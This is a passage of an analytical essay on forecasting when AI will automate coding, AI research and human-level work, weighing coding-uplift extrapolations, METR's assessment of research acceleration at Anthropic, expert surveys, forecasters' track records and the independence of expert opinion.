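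### Forecasting from the speed-up of programmers

The AI Futures Project came to see the same weakness, and acknowledged in its August 2026 update that perhaps no finite time horizon corresponds to Automated Coder. It now gives most weight to coding uplift, its name for the speed-up of a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the model tracks the amount above 1 and assumes that it doubles at regular intervals:

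months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log2((target speed-up − 1) / (present speed-up − 1))

Kokotajlo puts the speed-up at 2 now and 20 at Automated Coder, so the amount above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months at five months per doubling.

| Present speed-up | Target | Doubling time | Months to Automated Coder | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 5 months | 21 | May 2028 |
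| 1.2 | 20 | 5 months | 33 | May 2029 |
| 4 | 20 | 3.5 months | 9 | May 2027 |
| 2 | 32 | 5 months | 25 | September 2028 |

The last row uses the target that the project's full model implies. Because the formula takes a logarithm, an error in the target has little effect, but an error in the doubling time changes the wait proportionally. A doubling time of ten months, for example, would give 42 months instead of 21. In the full model, the doubling time shrinks as AI takes over more of the work, which helps explain why Kokotajlo's published median, November 2027, is earlier than the simple formula suggests.

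This is a better forecast than one based on the time horizon, because its target is in the same unit as its starting point. But nobody has measured the starting point well. Kokotajlo combined several sources to estimate a speed-up of 2. The lowest estimate came from a METR experiment, which found that programmers worked only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI. METR (2026) considers that result unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't accurately time people who ran several agents at once.

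The highest figure came from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, who on average said AI made them 4 times as productive. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, doubts the size of the reported gains because an earlier METR study found that programmers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. METR (2026) had also criticised the sample size, framing and calibration of Anthropic's staff survey. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately gave Kokotajlo an estimate between the extremes, that AI made AI researchers in general 1.7 times as productive.

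Counts of merged code also leave the size of the speed-up uncertain. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR argued that, on standard economic assumptions, the increase still implies a more than twofold speed-up.

The doubling time comes from the surveys too. In seven months, the speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported rose from 1.25 to 4. The amount above 1 went from 0.25 to 3, a twelvefold increase, or one doubling every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Anthropic's latest model at the time, Mythos Preview, was ahead of the company's usual trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it again, to five months, in deference to colleagues who felt progress was slower. If staff always exaggerate the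 amount above 1 by the same factor, the doubling time is still right, for the same reason that a constant error in METR's human times doesn't change the slope of its trend line. If staff exaggerated more as their enthusiasm grew over those seven months, the estimated doubling time would be too short.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

METR published stronger evidence in November 2026, after spending eleven weeks examining whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. It had access to internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, and conducted about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR wouldn't be surprised if the figure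 were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The published case depends largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

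Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The company had publicly said in August that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same document.

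After only a year of faster growth, a lasting acceleration is also hard to distinguish from a single jump. Anthropic's own fit from April used a line with a bend, and moving the bend one model later raised the acceleration from 1.9 to 4.3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit one big step in the spring followed by the old pace, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. A LessWrong user drew the lines differently in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a jump followed by a smaller acceleration, to 1.63 times the old rate, fits quite well. The index also has no natural unit. "Twice as fast" means twice as many points a year, and nobody can say how many points separate a good programmer from a good lawyer.

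Doubling the overall pace requires a much larger speed-up for each researcher, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra now works at METR, but not on this assessment. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods, and researchers speed up only the methods. Suppose each normally contributes half. If computing power keeps growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total:

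½ + (3 × ½) = 2

Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, progress on methods grows with the square root of labour, so tripling progress requires labour to become nine times (3²) as productive. Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find and arrives at very roughly ten. Anthropic employees informally report about twelve.

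Squaring also magnifies errors. Under the same assumptions, METR's lower figure of 1.3 would require a labour speed-up of only 2.6, and its upper figure of 3 would require 25, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

Cotra's estimate is hard to reconcile with the August forecast. If the speed-up had been 2 in August and the amount above 1 had doubled every five months, it would have been about 2.5 in November, a quarter of Cotra's figure of ten. Coding is probably the part of research that AI speeds up most, so the coding figure should be the higher of the two. With ten as the present speed-up, the formula gives Automated Coder in a little over five months instead of 21. Either the August figure was far too low or Cotra's chain of assumptions overstates the gain, and there isn't enough published evidence to tell which.

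Cotra adds that if the acceleration is self-reinforcing, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in that time, but the material Anthropic redacted includes METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks.

### From coding to research, and from research to everything else

Even a correct date for Automated Coder wouldn't be a date for human-level AI, because AI research also requires choosing a question, designing an experiment that could answer it and noticing when the answer is misleading. METR's November update included tasks of this kind. METR's staff considered none of the models' new tests of AI ability useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had already seen Mythos 5 make poor choices about which measures of success to pursue in an open-ended research task.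 It thought Mythos 5.2 probably couldn't fully automate AI research.

The August update mentions some contrary evidence. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched expert researchers at judging which research directions would work. But those tasks had answers that could be checked, and AI can already largely handle tasks of that kind.

Forecasters usually bridge the gap by estimating a delay. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt guessed that once AI could do month-long programming tasks with 80% reliability, automating all research engineering would take about two more years, and automating the rest of AI research would take another three months to a year and a half. These guesses are careful, but they aren't based on a series of measurements.

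The part of Greenblatt's forecast that was based on measurements has already been tested. With a doubling time of 170 days, the horizon would have reached one week in mid-2027, but it did so by November 2026. Greenblatt underestimated the trend, though this doesn't show whether the guessed delays are too long or too short.

The step from research to all human work is even larger. METR found similar exponential growth in other kinds of task, but from different starting levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If horizons in a field were a thousandth as long as in software and doubled every four months, they would need ten doublings, or more than three years, to reach software's current level. Even this estimate can't be made for much work, including the kind of management at which the AI running a café failed, because nobody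 has comparable measurements over time.

### A trend that has to break

A precise measurement doesn't guarantee a good extrapolation. AI companies' revenue is easier to measure than their programmers' productivity, and it has been growing faster each year. Todd puts the growth at 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was in the range of $10 billion a year by early 2026.

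If Anthropic's revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $100 trillion in early 2030, nearly the size of today's world economy. In the first months of 2026 it grew faster, doubling about every eight weeks. If that pace had continued, it would have equalled today's world economy by early 2028.

Nobody expects this to happen. Early growth comes from new customers and from money that existing customers used to spend on something else, and both run out. A company whose machines did most of the world's work might earn revenue on that scale, but a forecaster who relies on this has assumed the outcome they were using the trend to predict.

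The AI Futures Project has three ways of estimating when Automated Coder will arrive, based on revenue, coding uplift and the time horizon. It expected revenue growth to slow soon, so it assumed that revenue would multiply by five to seven each year instead of by ten. That is sensible, but it makes part of the forecast depend on an opinion about when growth will slow. The time horizon has no obvious ceiling like revenue's, since tasks can always be longer. But it depends on growth in computing power and spending, which has to slow.

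### Why extrapolation can also be too cautious

Most of the objections so far suggest that measured trends make human-level AI look too close. Erdil (2025) argues the opposite in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, published by Epoch AI. Erdil accepts that extrapolation works well for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level. But for tasks AI can't do at all, Erdil argues that extrapolation leads forecasters to assume that future systems will be better versions of present ones.

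In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne expected computers to do best at tasks where a programmer could write rules for every contingency. Within a decade, neural networks were doing tasks for which nobody had written rules. The researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do left out programming, mathematics and answering questions about a text. Extrapolating each ability in that table would have missed the ones that mattered most in 2025. Erdil makes a similar complaint about the economist Daron Acemoglu, who counted the tasks that existing models could help with and estimated in 2024 that AI would add only 0.7% to economic output in ten years.

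METR's curve shows how this can happen. If b is 1 and a task is 32 times as long as an AI's horizon, the AI succeeds about 3% of the time. After the horizon doubles five times, which takes twenty months at four months per doubling, the success rate is 50%. A forecaster who drew a straight line through the first few scores, all close to zero, would have expected a wait of many years. For the same reason, METR's finding that no AI-designed test was useful is a poor guide to how models will do in 2028.

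But a score of zero is equally consistent with a long wait, so Erdil bases a date on a comparison with the brain. Erdil estimates that developers already have roughly as much computing power and data as a person uses, and lack only an equally good learning algorithm. Erdil assumes that finding one will take a total amount of computation between what the field has used so far (10^26 to 10^30 operations) and 10^45 operations, with each factor of ten equally likely. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 factors of ten, giving up to a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. Erdil halves this to allow for doubts about the model, then says the true figure should be significantly above 10%, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

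This calculation has the same weakness as Cotra's biological anchors. The range from 10^30 to 10^45 and the equal probability given to each factor of ten are both unmeasured assumptions. Erdil argues persuasively that forecasters shouldn't treat AI's present weaknesses as permanent, but the alternative is openly more speculative than the trends it would replace.

### Which parts pass as extrapolation

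The four questions from the start can now be put to each of these forecasts.

| Forecast | Measured? | Process understood and still running? | Target in the same unit? | Every step known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's horizon on similar tasks, a year or two ahead | Yes, with estimates for the longest tasks | Largely | Yes | Probably |
| Automated Coder from coding uplift | Poorly | Partly | Yes | Unclear |
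| Anthropic's revenue several years ahead | Yes | Not for long | Yes | No |
| Full automation of AI research | Only in part | Partly | No | No |
| Human-level AI | Only in part | Partly | No | No |

Only the forecast in the first row passes comfortably. The prediction that the horizon on METR's kind of task will reach a month of human work during 2027 is an extrapolation, and a slowdown to the old seven-month doubling time would delay that only to early 2028. The Automated Coder forecast is borderline. Its method is sound, but plausible starting values give dates from May 2027 to May 2029. Better experiments could narrow that range. For example, METR could repeat its randomized pilot with many more tasks, including some whose results take human judgement to assess.

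Dates for the last two rows combine an extrapolation with a guess about the years after it, and the guess may cover more time than the extrapolation. For example, a forecaster who expects Automated Coder in 2028 and human-level AI in 2031 has extrapolated the first two years and relied on judgement for the last three. The forecaster should give a wider range for those three years than for the first two.

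## Check the experts against their record

Nearly every forecast of human-level AI relies on somebody's judgement for at least the last few years it covers. Readers usually can't assess that judgement directly, but they can check how accurate the forecaster, or similar people, have been in the past. The founders of the field expected human-level AI decades too soon, while most people who made forecasts about 2025 and 2026 underestimated AI progress.

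### Who answers the surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the longest series of surveys of AI researchers. It asks people who have published at leading AI conferences when HLMI will be feasible, among other questions.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |

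The project invited authors from two conferences in 2016 and 2022, and from six conferences and journals in 2023. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a survey from December 2024, whose respondents expected advanced AI "sooner than we thought", according to the paper's subtitle. AI Impacts published those results 21 months later, in September 2026.

A response rate of 15% is fairly normal for a survey of this size. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a review of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, with about 10% expected when more than 20,000 people are invited. AI Impacts invited roughly 20,000 in 2023. A larger recent survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 4%.

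A more serious concern is that the people who ignored the invitation may think differently. AI Impacts tried to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they replied by paying respondents and describing the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because they objected to the later questions. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were somewhat less likely to reply, and those who did reply expected HLMI earlier than other respondents, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

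Sarma and colleagues mention a bias in the other direction, since people optimistic about a field may be more likely to appear in a survey of it. Some researchers also refuse to take part on principle. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which criticised how the survey framed its questions about human extinction, reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined. Grace knows of a few such refusals and thinks they are too rare to change the results much.

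The respondents' narrow expertise is a more serious limitation. In 2023, only 10.3% said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them. As Alexander points out in *Through a Glass Darkly*, many of them work on improving a vision program or a robot arm, and may never have considered when machines will do everything. Knowing today's methods well doesn't give them a way to predict when future ones will arrive. Grace herself says to treat the answers as rough estimates, but defends collecting them because governments will act on somebody's guess anyway.

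### The same people, different dates

Respondents expect HLMI much sooner when the survey asks them for a year than when it asks for a probability. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw answers from 2023. The medians were:

| Asked for a year | | Asked for a probability | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance | in 5 years | Within 10 years | 10% |
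| 50% chance | in 20 years | Within 20 years | 30% |
| 90% chance | in 50 years | Within 40 years | 50% |

The two groups were random halves of one population, so their answers should agree. Yet people asked to name a year put an even chance 20 years away, while people asked to name a probability put it 40 years away. (Grace and colleagues' figures of 17 and 34 years come from curves fitted to these answers.) A gap can appear even on an easy question. In 2016, researchers asked for a year gave AI an even chance of sorting unfamiliar objects into classes by 2020, while those asked for a probability gave it an even chance by 2026.

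Someone who had already worked out a forecast would give the same answer to both questions. A large gap suggests that many respondents formed their forecasts as they read, using the numbers they were shown as a starting point.

The analyst must then choose how to combine thousands of answers. A plain average of the years is useless because a few people enter enormous numbers. When respondents were asked how many years it would take for full automation of labour to have a 10% chance, the mean answer was about 508,000 and the median was 40. Grace and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaging the probabilities for each year. The curve has too few adjustable parts to pass through all three of a respondent's answers, and in one bad case it turned a 90% chance within 150 years into 99.98%. Adamczewski found that better curves made little difference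 to the combined result.

Two of Adamczewski's other choices mattered more. He merged the questions about tasks and occupations, and took the median probability for each year instead of the mean. This gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The familiar 2047 date comes from the same survey. He was very unsure that the median was the better choice, and preferred to quote only the 20% and 80% dates.

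He also showed how much the experts disagree, which a single date hides. For automation by 2048, the middle half of them gave chances from 1% to 60%. When asked whether machines could do every occupation by 2100, one large group gave a chance near zero and another gave a chance near 100%, so an average of about 50% would describe a view few held.

### Thirteen years in fourteen months

The forecast date for HLMI barely moved between 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) put it at 2059, two years earlier than the 2016 survey had, and the project later revised it to 2060. Researchers who answered in October 2023, fourteen months after the previous survey, said 2047, which cut the expected wait from 38 years to 24. AI Impacts reported that the dates for the two questions about human-level performance had moved earlier by between one and five decades.

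The wider pool of respondents might explain part of the thirteen-year shift, but the obvious cause is the AI systems that companies released between the surveys. ChatGPT appeared three months after the 2022 survey closed, and GPT-4 followed in March 2023. OpenAI had built both mainly by scaling up known methods. If the 2060 date had rested on an estimate of how much computation or how many discoveries were still needed, it would be hard to explain why these releases moved it so far.

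In 2016, Grace asked a panel of experts when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high school history essay. By Alexander's grading, six milestones came before the panel's median date and six came after. Only one, beating people at the video game *Angry Birds*, fell outside the panel's 90% confidence range. The panel gave the right year for the history essay, 2023.

The 2022 panel answered the same questions and did very badly. Its dates were too late for all nine milestones that had already happened or soon would, and for eight of them it had given less than a 10% chance of their happening so early. Some had happened before the panel answered. For example, a program beat champion poker players in 2019, but the panel expected this in 2027. ChatGPT then met five more milestones within three months, though the panel had expected them to take between four and ten years.

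Respondents seem to have sorted the milestones by how hard they sounded and given each group a standard wait, a few years for the easy ones and about fifty for the hardest. These waits happened to work in 2016 but were badly wrong in 2022. Alexander connects this with Platt's law, the observation that forecasters always place human-level AI about thirty years ahead, which is near enough to interest an audience and far enough to avoid awkward questions about how it will happen. The milestone dates only partly fit this pattern, because over six years the typical date moved three years later, whereas a constant wait would have moved it six.

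The surveyed researchers were too cautious about some milestones and too optimistic about others. In 2016 they expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066, about forty years too late. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well as the best humans by 2021, but in 2026 Ege Erdil didn't expect robots to reach even roughly human speed at it until 2027. Alexander found a correlation of just 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the researchers expected AI to reach the milestones and the actual order.

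A large revision can be a reasonable response to surprising evidence, and the researchers who moved to 2047 were almost certainly better informed than those who had said 2060. Repeated revisions in the same direction are a problem, because a consistent forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold after next year's news. Suppose someone gives AI a 30% chance of reaching a milestone by 2040. They may think they are equally likely to say 20% or 40% next year, but if they expect to say 40% whatever happens, they should say 40% now.

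Forecasters were revising their predictions again in late 2026. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that some experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027 because AI was speeding up AI research. These experts at least gave a cause that people have tried to measure, and METR's work at Anthropic gives it some support.

### The founders' dates

In 1950 Turing predicted that in about fifty years people could program computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 binary digits to play his imitation game well. An average interrogator would "not have more than 70 per cent chance" of identifying them after five minutes. By 2000 an ordinary home computer had far more storage than that, but no program could play the game that well. Turing could extrapolate from existing hardware, but the programming needed methods nobody had.

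Later pioneers made bolder predictions. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able "within twenty years" to do "any work a man can do". In 1967 Marvin Minsky expected researchers to largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence "within a generation". In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as predicting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years, though he disputed the quotation.

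These forecasters were the leading AI experts of their time. Newell and Simon had written a program that proved theorems in logic, and they assumed that similar methods would work on ordinary tasks. Researchers at the front of a field can see how fast they are solving the current problems, but not how many more they will have to solve.

Armstrong and Sotala tried to find out whether such failures were typical. Their colleagues Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had searched the literature from the 1950s onward and collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave some kind of date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala assigned a median date to each of the 95. Experts and amateurs alike most often predicted that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away. The experts' dates contradicted one another, and resembled both the amateurs' dates and the dates in forecasts that had already failed. The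 data didn't support a popular joke that forecasters always place AI just before their own deaths.

Most of the 95 predicted dates had not arrived by 2012, so the comparison couldn't directly show how accurate the experts were. But experts who contradict one another can't all be right. If one says 2020 and another says 2080, we already know that at least one of them has made a large error, and their expertise doesn't help us choose between them.

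The database is also limited to published statements, and people who think nobody can date human-level AI have little reason to publish a date, so it probably leans towards confident people with something exciting to announce. The common prediction that human-level AI is 15 to 25 years away also isn't always wrong. Someone who made it in 1970 was much too early, but someone who made it in 2012 was predicting 2027 to 2037, which many well-informed people now find reasonable. The later forecasters may turn out to be right even if they knew nothing that the earlier ones didn't.

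### Too late, for a change

The best-documented recent errors, by contrast, were forecasts that progress would be slower than it was. In the survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI's solution came 21 months after the survey. The LEAP panel did better. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), co-written by Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who identified superforecasters, reports that the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. A solution in 2026 is consistent with that forecast, though the panel was evidently not counting on one so soon.

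Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours who had made many of the same forecasts himself, checked which groups had best predicted AI progress over about eighteen months up to October (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts came closer but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic.

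| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
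| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had expected faster progress than most on both tests in the table, but he still underestimated it. He had also given AI a 7% chance of solving a major mathematical problem by the end of 2027.

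Todd identifies two mistakes in his forecasts. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last, so he often placed his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was reasonable, but the new trend continued. He also made an arithmetic error. When ability grows by a steady factor, a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, but he tended to treat it as a sign that a score of 10% would next rise to 12%.

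The superforecasters' poor showing is understandable. They earned their reputation largely on political questions with deadlines a few months away, where the best guess is often that nothing dramatic will happen. That habit produces bad forecasts when the thing being forecast is growing several-fold each year.

Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now. They underestimated how well AI would do in tests but not how quickly it would change the economy, which is a good reason not to use their errors about one to correct their forecasts of the other.

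Todd's scoring deserves some caution, because he chose which forecasts to include and was one of the people he graded. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is less favorable to famous forecasters. By September 2026, it had settled five forecasts and marked four as misses. In the four misses, Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman that agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Dario Amodei that AI would be writing 90% of code that year.

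The two verdicts can be reconciled fairly easily. The anonymous site picks the loudest predictions, and it marks a forecast that comes true six months late as wrong, just like one that never comes true. By mid-2026 AI was doing most of the programming at leading companies, so Amodei's date was off by about a year. Hinton's error is much larger. Todd suggests, as a rule of thumb, that whatever company leaders promise in six months will take six to eighteen. Nobody has checked whether that factor of one to three holds over longer periods, but if it does, Demis Hassabis's "two to three years" from October 2026 would mean anything from late 2028 to late 2035.

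### How AI 2027 has done so far

The boldest detailed forecast of the period, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a month-by-month story of how AI might automate its own development and become superhuman by the end of 2027. Todd cites the team's own assessment that events have since moved at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, and he considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of all.

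At that pace, an event that the scenario places in April 2027, two years after its publication, would happen 3 to 10 months late, between the summer of 2027 and early 2028. The pace varies across the scenario, and revenue has grown faster than predicted. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Events can run behind the scenario and still match its authors' forecast. They explained afterwards that 2027 had been the year they thought most likely, and that their median dates were somewhat later. The medians were later because the date could slip by decades but could hardly be more than a year or two earlier. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance, no later year more than 12%, and earlier years almost nothing, then 2027 is their most likely year, but they still think it will probably take longer. A scenario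 built around the most likely year should therefore usually turn out a little fast.

The forecasters graded their own work, and "pace" combines many separate measures, so the result depends on how they weighted them. More importantly, the graded period covers the part of the scenario in which AI becomes a better programmer. The most contentious claims concern what happens after AI takes over the research, and no one can grade those yet.

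### From eighteen months to several decades

The forecasters who did best on 2025 and 2026 don't necessarily have the most reliable date for human-level AI. Suppose one forecaster expects the present trend to continue until it reaches human-level AI in 2030. Another expects the same trend until 2028, then a long stall while people search for a missing technique, with human-level AI in 2060. They make identical predictions for 2025, 2026 and 2027, so the accuracy of those predictions gives no reason to prefer one forecaster to the other.

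Even a short record can count against a forecaster. Someone who forecast human-level AI in 2060 because they expected language models to stop improving in 2025 was wrong about the models and needs a new reason for the date. Readers should therefore look for any near-term prediction behind a long-range forecast and check it.

The recent successes and failures also provide less evidence than their number suggests. Scores on mathematics and programming tests, METR's time horizon and the revenue of AI companies all rose quickly because AI was improving quickly. Forecasters would have done well on all of them if they expected fast progress and badly if they expected a slowdown, so ten such questions test little more than a single guess about the pace. The 2016 panel looked very accurate on a dozen milestones, but six years later a panel with the same habits looked very inaccurate.

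AI seems unusually hard to forecast, even at short range. Alexander reports an analysis by Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. Grilo compared the site's forecasts with those from Laplace's rule, which uses only how often similar events have happened. Metaculus users beat the rule on both the full set and the AI questions, but their advantage on the AI questions was only about 70% as large. This may just be because users chose harder questions about AI.

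There is little research on long-range forecasts in other fields. Tetlock spent two decades scoring political experts, and wrote in *Superforecasting* (2015) that their accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. But when Tetlock and colleagues (2023) examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead, they found that specialists did better than other forecasters at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, though not at predicting changes of national borders. They chose both subjects because they change slowly. AI changes much faster, which makes it much harder to forecast.

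In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser looked for old forecasts that could show how well people predict events ten or more years away. He found plenty, but most were too vague to score or gave no probabilities. He concluded that we mostly don't know how good people are at this. His study is therefore not evidence that long-range forecasting is impossible, or that a record like Todd's carries over to 2050.

Better records are now accumulating. In 2025, LEAP's median expert expected that by 2030 AI would assist in 18% of American working hours, about four times the 2025 level, and use 7% of the country's electricity. Forecasts like these come from a known panel and specify dates and quantities, so they will allow a fair test of five-year forecasts about AI in a few years, though a fair test of thirty-year forecasts will take thirty years.

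### Interests and echoes

Company leaders have an obvious reason to say that human-level AI is close, because saying so attracts investors and staff. Other people have incentives too, though these are less often noticed. A campaigner for regulation is more persuasive if the danger is near. An academic whose own approach lost students and grants to language models has a reason to hope that language models fail. Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, who think present methods lack something essential, have both founded companies to develop what they think is missing.

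Experts' opinions do vary with where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But researchers at universities were more sceptical than those at the leading companies that it would cause explosive growth.

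People at the companies may know more because they see unreleased systems, or their colleagues' enthusiasm and their own shares may sway them. Checking their past forecasts can show which matters more, in a way that interviews can't. Todd's scoring suggests that, for events about a year away, the companies' inside knowledge has outweighed their bias. Nobody has inside knowledge of events ten years away, so access to unreleased systems helps less with those forecasts, while their financial incentive stays the same.

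People in the field don't all talk as their employers' interests would suggest. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. This suggests that money is not their only concern, though it is a view about what should happen and gives no date.

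Universities have a more respectable reason for caution. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, compares science to a court that refuses to hear some good evidence because its rules about what counts protect it from everyone's biases. These rules also delay agreement. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, about eighty years before scientists reached anything like a consensus. If human-level AI were ten years away, a consensus that formed that slowly would come too late. But we remember Arrhenius because he was right. There were many lone voices in 1896, and readers at the time couldn't easily tell which one to believe.

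Agreement among experts is also weaker evidence when they have learned from one another. The extent of this is simple to work out if each expert's error is about the same size and any two errors have a correlation of r, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. Averaging N experts then reduces the error only as much as averaging this many independent ones:

equivalent number of independent experts = N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

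If the correlation between experts' errors, r, is just 0.1, the 2,778 respondents to the 2023 survey provide about as much information as ten independent experts, and the 25 people Field and colleagues interviewed provide about as much as seven. A huge survey can accurately measure what researchers think, but averaging their answers doesn't remove a mistake they share, such as judging progress by the latest chatbot.

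People who expect human-level AI soon are linked by shared funding, colleagues and data. Open Philanthropy paid for Cotra's biological anchors, Davidson's study of base rates and Muehlhauser's work on definitions. Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's report, graded the researcher surveys and co-wrote *AI 2027*. Cotra now works at METR, whose time horizon became one of the main inputs to the forecasts of Alexander's co-authors. None of this is improper, and these people criticise one another in public more than most academics do. But their forecasts aren't independent, so five of them near 2030 are weaker evidence for that date than five independent forecasts would be.

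Organisers can make this worse without meaning to. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* complained of an echo chamber. The commenter said the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, recommended memos by central figures who held those ideas, and then polled the guests, so they could report that leading thinkers agreed. The commenter guessed that the guests represented perhaps 30% of the thinking on the subject.

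Sceptics form circles too. Many trained in the same departments, remember the same broken promises from the 1970s and 1980s, and repeat the same few arguments about what language models lack. Three-quarters of the researchers in the AAAI survey doubted that scaling would produce AGI, but presumably many of them relied on the same arguments.

Readers who want more than one opinion need to know where each forecaster's numbers come from. Two people who start from METR's chart share an estimate of the trend, so only their guesses about what happens when it ends are separate. A computer scientist at a company, an economist who studies how slowly firms adopt new machines and a sceptic who has recently changed their mind are more likely to have made different mistakes.

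## Combine the evidence and decide what the forecast is good for

Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2046, twenty years from now. Human-level AI here means AGI as Tom Davidson defined it for his base rates, which covers only cognitive work. A reader can test the 50% by rebuilding it from two possibilities. Either present methods are enough, given more computing power, better data and ordinary engineering improvements, or someone still has to find at least one missing technique.

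### Splitting the forecast in two

Call the chance that present methods are enough w. Then:

chance by 2046 = w × (chance if they are enough) + (1 − w) × (chance if they are not)

If the first possibility is true, we assume an 80% chance of human-level AI by 2046, because trends in computing power put most estimates of what it requires within reach by then. The other 20% covers wars, deliberate slowdowns and a requirement far larger than expected. If the second is true, we assume 11%, the base rate for someone who knows only that seventy years of attempts have failed. The combined forecast is about 25% if w, the weight on the first possibility, is 0.2, about 45% if w is 0.5, and 66% if w is 0.8.

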